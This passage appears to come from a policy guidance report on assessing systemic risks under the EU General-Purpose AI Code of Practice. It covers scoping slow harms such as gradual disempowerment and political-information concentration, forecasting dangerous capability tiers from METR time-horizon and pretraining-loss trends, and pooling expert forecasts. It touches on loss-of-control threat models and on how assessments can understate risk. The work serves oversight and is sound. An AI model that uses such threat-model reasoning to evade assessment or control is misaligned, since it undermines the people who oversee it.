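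This dispute has limited bearing on scoping because the Code lists concentration of power among its examples, which makes it a candidate risk whichever side is right. The reply's other main point matters more. It argues that society can deal with slow harms as they emerge, with help from better information and better AI. That is a reasonable argument for postponing work on harms that people can both see and reverse, but not on harms that are hard to notice or take many years to repair, which an assessor should put first among the slow harms.

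Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes things worse. In practice, people form movements, boycott products and elect governments that change course. The criticism is slightly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider resistance and argue that economic pressure could overcome it. But Jedlička is right that a scenario without opposition is incomplete, so an assessor should include at least one branch in which people resist.

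### One model, a model family or the whole market

The simplest choice is to assess one model, since the Code concerns risks that stem from "the model". Its glossary defines that term broadly, so that it generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. A signatory therefore cannot divide a model into separate versions for schools, hospitals and banks, and find each too small to matter.

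Successive models are more difficult to assess. If a provider replaces its main model every 18 months, four models may serve the same users within five years. A habit that takes four years to form will not fully develop while any one model is on the market, even though users see the same product throughout. For accumulative harms, it makes sense to do one assessment for the whole family and state in each Model Report what the new model adds. The Code lets signatories combine several models in one Model Report only if the assessment of one "cannot be understood without reference" to the others. That condition may well hold here, but a provider that is unsure can attach the same family assessment to each separate report.

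Some harms come from the AI market as a whole. Röttger and colleagues leave the disruption of labour markets out of their study because it results from the widespread use of AI in general. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly treats gradual loss of control as a risk to which many systems contribute, with no single defining event, and concludes that much of its management would happen downstream, as society adopts AI. This limits what a provider can do about the harm, but the provider still contributes to it.

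Measuring that contribution is the attribution problem. Suppose that five providers each serve as the main source of political information for 12 per cent of voters, making 60 per cent in total, and that serious harm begins at 50 per cent. One provider asks what would happen if it withdrew its model. If its users switched to the other four, the total would still be 60 per cent, and the provider would conclude that it makes no difference. All five could reach the same conclusion, and the harm would be attributed to none of them. If the users went back to newspapers instead, the total would fall to 48 per cent, below the threshold, so each provider's model would be necessary for the serious harm to occur.

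A provider can avoid this trap by reporting the size of the whole harm, its own share of the relevant use, and what its users would probably do without its model. The share (a fifth in this case) is a crude measure when harm begins suddenly at a threshold, but it cannot fall to zero for every provider at once. Any estimate of what users would do instead is speculative, so a provider should not dismiss a risk on that estimate alone.

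Calculating a share requires user numbers for the whole market, which no provider has. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies that offer access to models and serve more than a set number of users in total should report each model's monthly users, and that the enforcement authority should add up the figures. They point out that counting the customers who connect their own software to a model through a programming interface can greatly understate reach. A welfare agency with one account may have 5,000 caseworkers using it. They reject surveys for measuring a single model's reach, because people often do not know which model they are using, but accept that surveys could give reasonable estimates for products and model families. Surveys are therefore more useful for assessing a model family.

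### Two, five or ten years

No single period suits every risk, and a provider can use different ones within the same assessment.

| Period | Best suited to | Main reasons | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Sudden harms and known release plans | Forecasts of capability age quickly, and the rules may change | Ends before most slow harms appear |
| Five years | Harms that grow with use, and most accumulative harms | Covers several models and at least one full electoral cycle | Needs assumptions about models that do not exist yet |
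| Ten years | Harms that are hard to reverse | Allows time for damage to appear and for recovery to begin | Supports only rough, qualitative conclusions |

The European Commission says in its questions and answers on the Code that the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, so a two-year assessment period fits the review cycle. It also fits the pace of the technology. The UK's Government Office for Science developed a set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published them in April 2025. By June 2026, its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) had replaced them with entirely new narratives. The factors it had chosen as the main uncertainties lasted much better than the narratives built on them.

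Five years is a sensible default for the assessment period. European Parliament elections take place every five years, so any five-year period includes one, and a child can complete most of secondary school in that time. Most published scenarios run only to 2030, so a provider that starts in January 2027 has to extend them by about two years.

Looking ten years ahead is worth the effort when recovery is slow. In the welfare agency example, experienced staff leave by mid-2028 and the shortage is obvious by 2033. If new caseworkers need three years of training, the agency will not recover before 2036. An assessment that stopped in 2033 would identify the harm but badly underestimate how long it lasts. The Government Office for Science adds only a few paragraphs to each of its scenarios about the period to 2040, because outcomes become much less certain. A provider's ten-year section can be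 equally short, and should concentrate on whether anyone could still undo the damage and at what cost.

### Writing the scenarios

Measure 2.2 of the Code requires signatories to develop "appropriate" scenarios for every risk they have identified, and lets them decide how many to develop and in how much detail. A usable scenario for a slow harm identifies the factors that could change the course of events, describes several courses that could result, lists early signs of each, and explains step by step how the model could lead to the harm.

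The Government Office for Science explains its method for building scenarios in enough detail to copy. In 2023, it chose five factors that were both important and highly uncertain and described two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. Analysts removed the ones that made no sense, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition scores six factors from one to five: capability, access to models, security, adoption, loss of jobs and global cooperation. This allows 15,625 combinations, but there are again five final scenarios. A provider studying one risk needs far fewer combinations. Three factors with two outcomes each give eight, and three or four of these will usually be enough.

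The other main set of scenarios comes from the OECD. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, models in 2030 still need a lot of human help with tasks that take people hours. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The paper gives no probabilities because the experts consulted had little confidence in any prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes the same four scenarios and adds the causes that could lead to each. Progress might stall, for instance, because larger training runs bring smaller gains or because investment falls.

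These scenarios use information up to October 2025, and the lowest one is already out of date because it assumes that rapid gains end after 2025, but they continued. According to the Government Office for Science, the length of software task that leading models could complete about half the time rose from roughly four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. An assessor can still include a scenario in which progress stalls, but the stall has to begin later and at a much higher level of capability.

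The OECD set is a good starting point for sudden harms because it describes capability in detail. It is less useful for slow harms, which depend more on how people use the models. The UK set also covers adoption and market concentration. In one of its narratives, "Slow Burn", capability and adoption both receive the lowest score, yet many young people still come to depend on AI companions for friendship, therapy and romance. Although the narrative is fictional, it gives a reason not to assume that slower progress would prevent slow harms.

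Governments are the main audience for both sets, and for similar work such as the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*. None of these scenarios follows the effects of one company's model, so a provider has to write that part itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a debate about detailed AI scenarios that also applies to the provider's work. Supporters say that setting out separate steps forces critics to identify the one they doubt, while sceptics reply that a series of plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Both are right, so the provider should give the evidence for each step, and say what could stop the scenario at that point, before anyone estimates the scenario's probability.

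The UK scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them. A provider can likewise leave out its own future safeguards, which it may later weaken or abandon. It should still include everyone else's reactions, since users, competitors and regulators will respond whatever the provider does.

### An example: political information from a few models

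Suppose a provider's assistant has 50 million monthly users in the EU in January 2027, and three other companies serve most of the remaining market. The provider wants to assess the risk to democratic processes if people come to rely on these few assistants for political information. It chooses a five-year horizon, to January 2032, which includes the 2029 European elections and at least one national election in every member state. It assesses its whole model family because it expects to replace the current model three times in that time.

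It first defines the harm, so that people can later tell whether it has happened. The harm occurs when, in at least one member state, most voters get their political information from a few models that share the same serious errors or omissions, and no independent source has enough readers to correct them. The path to this harm has five steps.

1. Voters begin to ask an assistant about politics before they look anywhere else. This step fails if people use assistants for work but not for news.
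2. The leading models share the same gaps. Hobbs and colleagues note that AI performs much worse on reasoning tasks in languages with little training data, so voters in a small member state may get poorer answers from all four assistants. This step fails if the providers make different mistakes.
3. Fewer people visit news sites, which lose income and close local newsrooms. Licence fees from AI companies could prevent this.
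4. With fewer reporters at work, the models have less new information to draw on, and their errors last longer. Public funding for journalism would weaken this step.
5. A close election, or an update that changes the models' answers shortly before one, turns the weakness into a crisis. Without such an event, the damage continues but may attract little attention.

If a fifth of the provider's users ask about politics and slanted answers change one in a hundred of their votes, 100,000 votes would change. Those votes could decide a close national election if most of them were in one country, but would hardly matter if they were spread across the EU. Experiments are needed to test whether slanted answers change votes at anything like this rate.

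The provider then chooses the factors that drive its scenarios. The most important are how heavily people rely on AI assistants, how many models share the market, and whether independent news outlets survive. The provider keeps three scenario branches.

| Branch | Situation in January 2032 | Early signs by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Concentrated reliance | Three or four models answer most political questions, and many local newsrooms have closed | More people name an assistant as their main news source, few open the articles it cites, and different models leave out the same facts |
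| Varied reliance | People use assistants just as much, but choose among many that differ from one another | Smaller providers gain users, answers to the same question diverge, and publishers earn more from licences |
| Backlash | A scandal has driven users away, but trust in other sources has fallen too | Parties campaign against AI, complaints rise, and users turn off political answers |

There are reasons besides balance to include the two milder branches. In the UK's "Open Frontier" scenario, many companies compete and freely downloadable models nearly catch up with the best, which would favour varied reliance. In "Slow Burn", populist parties campaign against AI, much as Jedlička would expect.

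Good early signs distinguish one branch from another. Growth in the number of users is a poor sign because it fits both concentrated and varied reliance. A rise in how many people follow an assistant's advice is also ambiguous. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in real use of language models, notes that deference is not harmful in itself. A voter who accepts a correct answer about where to vote has lost nothing. It is more worrying if people stop checking answers and accept wrong ones.

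The closure of newsrooms in the third step is probably the decisive moment in this example, because a provider can correct a slanted model within weeks, but a region that has lost its reporters may need many years to replace them. The assessment should therefore look for signs that precede the closures, such as falling visits to local news sites, and must not wait for a disputed election.

### How scoping goes wrong

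The easiest mistake is to assess only the four specified risks. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation concerns "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, but in the political information example, nobody intends to mislead anyone. A provider that tested only for strategic distortion could find no campaign or targeting and conclude that there was no problem. The definition of loss of control is also too narrow for gradual disempowerment, because each provider might still be able to switch off its model at any time, even though hospitals and agencies could no longer function without it.

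A provider can also make a slow harm look negligible by dividing up the assessment. Damage that looks serious for a model family over five years may look trivial for one model over 18 months, and smaller still if the assessor examines each member state separately. The opposite error is to list 40 risks and give each a paragraph, which leaves no time to work out any path to harm properly and gives the AI Office very little to check.

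Mistakes in scoping can also pass from one model to the next. Under Appendix 2 of the Code, a signatory may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, which relieves it of some duties, such as giving outside evaluators access for that risk. To qualify, the new model must not create a materially different risk scenario, score higher on the relevant benchmarks, or have any known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that materially increases the risk. If the provider missed a slow path to harm the first time, this comparison is unlikely to reveal it. None of these tests covers the number of users. A new model with the same scores and ten times as many users could pass them all, and could then be disqualified only under a general condition that there be no "other reasonable grounds" to think the risk has increased.

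## Forecasting when models will reach more dangerous capability levels

For its scenarios of sudden harm, a provider needs to know when it will have a model above the highest risk tier reached so far. It can calculate this date, its tier timeline, by extending the trend in a measurable score until the score reaches the next tier. The calculation takes a few minutes, but most of the work is choosing the score, deciding which past models to include, and judging how far to trust the trend.

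### What a tier timeline has to contain

Measure 1.1(2)(c) calls for a separate timeline for each systemic risk for which the signatory has defined tiers. Samwald and colleagues accept time ranges or probability distributions, and they allow signatories to draw on surveys and on forecasts made with other providers. They also require a justification that includes the assumptions and uncertainties.

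The relevant date is when the signatory has the model, even if the model is not for sale and only the signatory's own researchers use it. Some safeguards must be ready even earlier. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls for strong protection against theft before the developer builds a model that reaches its cyber tier. If that protection takes 18 months to install and the tier is 13 months away, the signatory has to start now and will probably have to delay the model.

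A risk without tiers needs no timeline. This leaves out many slow harms, which today's models may already be capable enough to cause.

### Defining the tier and choosing an indicator

A provider can forecast when a model will reach a capability tier only if it can tell when a model has reached it. METR's template describes its cyber tier as a model that could carry out damaging attacks by itself, at no more than the cost of human experts. To make this measurable, the template sets a threshold: the model must be able to solve, half the time, offensive cyber challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Another company might dispute the eight hours, but two testers with the same challenges should roughly agree on whether a model has reached the tier.

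Suppose a provider's best model can already solve 16-hour challenges half the time, and the provider sets its next tier at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. To forecast when a model will reach that tier, the provider needs an indicator, a quantity whose trend it can extend. The score that defines the tier is the most direct indicator, but a new test may have results for only two or three models, too few to establish a trend. The provider may then prefer an indicator that has a longer record but is less closely tied to the tier, and use the direct test as a check.

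Data on training compute go back many years, and a provider knows its own plans for compute better than any outsider does. Forecasters account for better algorithms by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get effective compute. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a provider's training compute grows fourfold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so its effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Suppose also that its past models could complete tasks five times as long with each tenfold increase in effective compute. Completing tasks ten times as long would then require about 27 times the effective compute, which would take 16 months to reach. The step from compute to task length is the weakest part of this forecast, because a new training method can change the relationship at any time. METR's template includes a light evaluation at every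 doubling of effective compute, which would give a provider the data to check whether the relationship still holds.

Benchmark scores are closer to what models can do, but a percentage score cannot exceed 100, so a straight-line forecast fails near the top. One remedy is to use log odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures, a scale on which 50, 73 and 88 per cent are evenly spaced. Another is to use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks and has no such ceiling. With an index like this, an assessor can estimate the years until models reach the tier by dividing the points still to gain by the points gained per year, but must first show which index score corresponds to the tier.

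### METR's task-length measure

METR measures task difficulty in hours of human work, which are easier to relate to a tier than an index score is. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR uses this measure to calculate a model's time horizon. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to attempt the task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's chance of success to task length. The model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

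A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and it doesn't mean the agent can do everything a person can do in that time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. A computer can check the answers, and the work requires no knowledge of a particular employer, so METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer.

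METR has struggled to find tasks hard enough for the newest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite contained only 19 software tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

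METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff considered none of the results useful.

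A provider with a 160-hour tier would probably have to build its own long tasks, which is expensive. Three human attempts at each of thirty 160-hour tasks would take 14,400 hours, or about seven and a half years of full-time work for one person. Cotra also doubts that the measure stays meaningful for tasks this long, because month-long projects can usually be divided into smaller pieces. A team of agents that can each complete 80-hour tasks might then make progress on a project of any size. Cotra expects this to work only partly, but a provider should still test teams of agents as well as single agents, because its models could otherwise have the dangerous ability before the score shows it.

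### From a trend to a date

To fit the trend, the provider plots the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and draws the best straight line through the points. The slope gives the doubling time. METR compared this exponential trend with a linear and a hyperbolic one for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. The date then follows from one formula:

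time to tier = doubling time × log2(threshold ÷ current value)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings remaining. Going from 16 to 160 hours is a tenfold increase, or 3.32 doublings. The provider reaches the tier in about 13 months if the doubling time is four months, or about 23 months if it is seven. These inputs are illustrative, but published estimates of the doubling time cover a similar range. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gives separate figures for different periods, and *METR Time Horizons* discusses a later METR update.

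| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend (ryan_greenblatt) | About 210 days | 23 months |
| 2024 (ryan_greenblatt) | About 185 days | 20 months |
| 2025, up to August (ryan_greenblatt) | About 135 days | 15 months |
| Recent models in the later update (*METR Time Horizons*) | About 3.5 months | 12 months |

The choice of period alone therefore moves the date by almost a year. The choice of tasks seems to matter less. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a revised task suite, most of the new horizons fell within the earlier confidence intervals. Recent models are the better guide if the provider can explain why progress sped up and expects the cause to last. Otherwise, the provider should report forecasts based on both a short and a long period.

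Uncertainty about the starting point can matter even more. Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of 12 hours was 3.7 doublings short of 160 hours, so with a doubling every four months, the horizon would reach 160 hours around May 2027. If the true horizon was 66 hours, it would have reached 160 by July 2026 at the same pace. If it was 5.3 hours and the doubling time is seven months, it would reach 160 in December 2028.

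The provider also has to compare the forecast date with its own training schedule to see which model might reach the tier. If the trend reaches 160 hours in February 2028, and the provider expects to finish large training runs in November 2027 and June 2028, the June model is more likely to reach the tier. But the November model would reach it if it were just three months ahead of the trend, so the provider should have its safeguards ready for the November model.

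### What the critics' objections do to the date

The same proportional increase in task length may be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily with the logarithm of task length elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A trend that includes many models from the 2-to-30-minute range may make later progress look faster than it will be, so a provider should check how its forecast changes when it leaves those models out.

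The estimates of how long the tasks take humans are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treats these estimates, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons were less stable, because a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster pace. Much of this error cancels out if the provider measures the model and the threshold with the same tasks, which is a good reason to define a tier by a test instead of a phrase such as "a month's work".

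A bigger objection is that benchmark tasks are unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from ECI scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 per cent success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months per doubling, models would reach the tier about 20 months later than forecast. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports that the two models with the highest ECI scores still failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

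Whether a provider should add those 20 months depends on the scenario. Naam compares against extrapolated horizons, not METR's direct measurements, and considers messy research work. Breaking into a computer is closer to METR's tasks because the attacker can see at once whether the attempt worked. A provider could reasonably make a large adjustment for a tier about running a laboratory and a small one for a tier about finding software flaws.

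### Widening the range

The provider then combines the uncertainties. Suppose its best estimate of the doubling time is 4.5 months, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 3 and 6.75. It expects 3.32 doublings, with an 80 per cent range of about 2.4 to 4.6. Multiplying the central values gives 15 months. If the errors in the two estimates are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 80 per cent range for the result is 9 to 25 months. Multiplying the two lowest values and the two highest would make the range too wide, because both errors are unlikely to be extreme together.

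That range still assumes that the trend continues. Suppose the provider gives this a 60 per cent chance, with a 25 per cent chance that progress becomes twice as fast and a 15 per cent chance that it becomes half as fast. The chance of reaching the tier within a year then rises from 30 to 40 per cent. The chance of still being below it after three years also rises, from 2 to 6 per cent. The three weights are judgements, which surveys and pooled forecasts can inform.

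For an estimate made in January 2027, the entry in the Framework could be quite short:

> A model reaches the next cyber tier when it has a 50 per cent success rate on 160-hour challenges. The company estimates a 40 per cent chance that it will have such a model by January 2028 and a 94 per cent chance by January 2030. It bases this estimate on its own models since 2025 and assumes two large training runs a year. It will revise the estimate if any model is more than one doubling ahead of the trend.

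The AI Office can question every number in this entry, and after January 2028 it can begin to compare them with events. It could not check a vaguer forecast, such as one that a more capable model will arrive "in the coming years".

### How trends break

In November 2026, OpenAI released data on pretraining that show how suddenly a steady trend can change. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each next piece of text. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use this measure, or its equivalent, perplexity, as a basis for shared safety standards.

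*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If a provider had set a tier at a loss 0.1 below its best model's, a careful extrapolation at the end of 2025 would have put that tier four and a half years away, when at the new rate it was less than eight months away.

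Thirteen models are not many for a fit with two slopes, and part of the bend could be measurement error. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's test set is small and that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into pieces. The post still treats the acceleration as real, which is the more plausible view given the size of the change.

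Whether the acceleration will continue over the next few years depends on its cause. If AI is now speeding up AI research, the fast pace could continue or increase. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes instead that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the pace should fall again when the company has caught up. Outsiders can only guess which explanation is right, but OpenAI's staff should know a good deal about it. A provider in this position ought to state which explanation its timeline assumes and how the timeline would change under the other.

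According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR pointed out in early December that neither the ECI nor another capability index, the MCI, departed from its trend when OpenAI's loss did. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer outputs. Capability can also rise while loss stays about the same. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the later o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results.

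Pretraining loss is therefore most useful as an early warning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that it can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning. A provider that sees an unexpectedly low loss can bring its forecast dates forward before the model is finished. A normal loss is less reassuring, because reinforcement learning may still make the model much more capable.

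A trend for the whole industry can mislead an individual provider. The ECI scores of the leading models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, but *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) points out that this was a change at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025. An Anthropic timeline based on the industry trend would have been too fast at first and too slow later. Trends can also differ between skills. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no external tools, possibly because recent training has focused on other kinds of work. A provider should therefore be cautious about applying a software trend to biology or persuasion.

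The change at Anthropic led other forecasters to revise their dates within days. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's version of the ECI had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup but had no decisive evidence.

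*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) responded to METR's assessment five days later. It forecasts when a company would rather rely on automated AI researchers than on the best human ones. In August, the forecaster who expected the fastest progress gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening before 2029. By 10 November, all the forecasters thought it would probably happen in 2027.

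A timeline that a signatory reviews only at its yearly Framework assessment could be badly wrong for most of a year. The Code also requires the signatory to update the Framework as appropriate to keep it current, and a rule such as the one-doubling trigger in the example gives the signatory a concrete test for when to do so. The signatory should avoid counting the same acceleration twice, since a doubling time from 2026 models already includes it.

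### Why crossing a tier is not the same as causing harm

How much risk a 50 per cent success rate implies depends on how the harm would happen. An attacker who needs to break into any one of ten similar companies, with a 50 per cent chance at each, has a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one success. If the attack instead has five steps that must all succeed, each with a 50 per cent chance, the attacker completes it only 3 per cent of the time. The provider should therefore use its risk scenario to choose the success rate for the tier, rather than copy METR's.

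Safeguards and defences also change after the forecast is made. If a provider limits a model's cyber abilities to vetted users, crossing the tier adds little risk until the controls fail or someone steals the model. Software companies can use the same abilities to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Serious harm can also occur before a model reaches the tier, for example if a skilled criminal supplies the judgement that a weaker model lacks.

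In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) propose two triggers, one based on capability and one on safety benchmarks. Only models that pass a capability threshold, or that providers intend for high-risk fields, would undergo the more expensive safety tests. A tier timeline fits the capability trigger. Providers can use it to see when the more thorough work has to be ready, but they need to estimate the expected harm separately.

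### What providers have published

Under the Code, a signatory must show the AI Office its unredacted Framework within five business days of confirming it, but the public has no right to see the Framework's estimates of when models will reach higher risk tiers. The signatory has to publish only a summary of the Framework, and only where that is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

Companies sometimes make public forecasts about dangerous capabilities. In June 2025, before the Code was final, OpenAI said it expected its upcoming models to reach the "High" level for biology in its own safety framework. The next month, it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. The forecast was right, but because "upcoming" set no deadline, it could not have been proved wrong. Lorica reports a more recent suggestion by Pachocki that a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could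 come as early as 2027. This is similarly hard to test, because it gives a date but no threshold, and "could" is compatible with any outcome.

Cotra's forecast of January 2026 is a better example for providers. It predicted the length of the METR software tasks that AI models would complete with a 50 per cent success rate by the end of the year. The median was 24 hours, and the 20th and 80th percentiles were about 15 and 40 hours. Because the forecast was so specific, Cotra could recognise by early March that it was much too low, and then guessed that the figure would exceed 100 hours. Even this forecast is difficult to check, since the original tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours. A provider should therefore build the test for its forecast before it needs the result.

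The AI Office can check a provider's forecasting record by comparing successive versions of its Framework, each of which must include a changelog that explains what changed and why. If the provider gives only one date for each risk, however, the AI Office might wait years to learn whether the forecast was right. Intermediate milestones would allow earlier checks. For example, if a provider's model can complete 16-hour tasks now, it would reach 128-hour tasks in a year if task length doubles every four months, but only about 52-hour tasks if it doubles every seven. Even a rough test should detect that difference.

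## Using expert judgement and forecasts pooled across providers

The weights of 60, 25 and 15 per cent that the cyber timeline gave to steady, faster and slower progress were somebody's judgement, not the result of a formula. For some risks a provider has to rely largely on such judgement, because it has only two or three comparable results on how far its models can change people's opinions, or no count of the caseworkers who have lost a skill. If it asks experts in a meeting where the most senior person speaks first, it may learn mainly what that person thinks. Structured elicitation is a set procedure for avoiding this. Experts answer a precise question separately, exchange reasons, revise their answers and later receive a score.

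### Writing a question that has an answer

Suppose a provider wants to know whether its models will become dangerously persuasive by the end of 2029. Ten experts would have ten ideas of what "dangerously" means, so their probabilities would not be comparable. The provider could ask this instead:

> By 31 December 2029, will an experiment find that a single conversation with one of the company's models shifts opinion on a political issue by at least 15 percentage points more than a leaflet does, measured a month later? The experiment must randomly assign at least 2,000 adults in the EU. The company will run such an experiment every year, and three named outside researchers will settle any dispute about the result.

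The promise of a yearly experiment matters most. Without it, the answer could be "no" simply because nobody looked.

Resolution rules, which determine how a question will be settled, must also still work when the things they refer to change. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey by AI Digest, a publisher of AI explainers, that asked, among other things, whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models in four areas during 2025. In April, OpenAI replaced the framework that contained those ratings with one that does not track persuasion, so the persuasion question was never resolved. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to void the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks too, but Epoch AI later counted it as a "yes" because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition. Signatories also revise their Frameworks, so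 a question about a risk tier should quote the tier's definition in full and specify who will apply it if the company drops it.

Experts also need correct background figures. The survey gave the best score on Cybench, a set of 40 professional hacking challenges, as 35 per cent, although a US government institute had already measured 45 per cent. Its information on company revenue was based partly on a figure that was several months old. Because the field moves fast, the organiser should date every figure and recheck it on the day the survey opens.

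### Estimates, reasons and revision

For the persuasion question, a panel of 10 to 15 people might include researchers who study persuasion, election officials, engineers who know the company's training plans, and forecasters with a good record in other fields. At least half should come from outside the company. Each panellist privately writes down a probability and the reasons for it.

The organiser then circulates the estimates and reasons without names. Perhaps one panellist answered 40 per cent after seeing an unpublished experiment in which a new training method doubled the effect, while another answered 5 per cent because earlier effects had faded within weeks. Neither knew about the other's evidence. The panellists discuss the evidence and privately revise their estimates. This process resembles the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s.

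The organiser should not press for agreement. If the estimates still range from 5 to 40 per cent after the discussion, the provider should report that range, because a single figure would hide the disagreement. But if the panellists interpreted the question differently, the organiser has to rewrite it and start again.

It helps to ask the same people the same question again later, because if the panel's membership changes between rounds, a change in the average may reflect only the change in membership. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) explains that the *Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), which surveys experts and the public every month, first did this in its eighth wave.

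### Combining the estimates

Suppose three panellists give final estimates of 5, 10 and 40 per cent. Their mean is 18.3 per cent and their median, the middle value, is 10 per cent. A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The three odds are 0.0526, 0.1111 and 0.6667. The cube root of their product is about 0.157, which converts back to a probability of 0.157 ÷ 1.157, or 13.6 per cent.

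The methods react differently when one panellist takes an extreme position.

| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, 10%, 40% | 18.3% | 10% | 13.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 40% | 16.7% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 5%, 10%, 90% | 35.0% | 10% | 27.3% |

The mean is preferable when the panellists hold rival theories and the provider cannot tell which is right. If each of the three is equally likely to be right, the overall probability is 18.3 per cent. For a severe harm, the mean also preserves the influence of a single well-informed warning that everyone else has dismissed.

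The median suits large panels in which some answers may be careless or tactical, since a few extreme values barely change it. With three people, it discards a lot of information, as the last row of the table shows.

The geometric mean of odds works best with skilled forecasters who have thought carefully about small probabilities. The gap between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent is a large difference of opinion, and it strongly affects the geometric mean of odds but has almost no effect on the arithmetic mean. If new evidence doubles everyone's odds, the combined odds also double. A single answer of zero makes the result zero, so the organiser should set a minimum, such as 0.1 per cent.

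A provider should choose its method before it sees the answers, or it will be tempted to pick the most convenient of the three results.

### Scoring the forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. The scorer counts an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, subtracts this from the forecast probability, squares the difference, and averages the squares over all questions:

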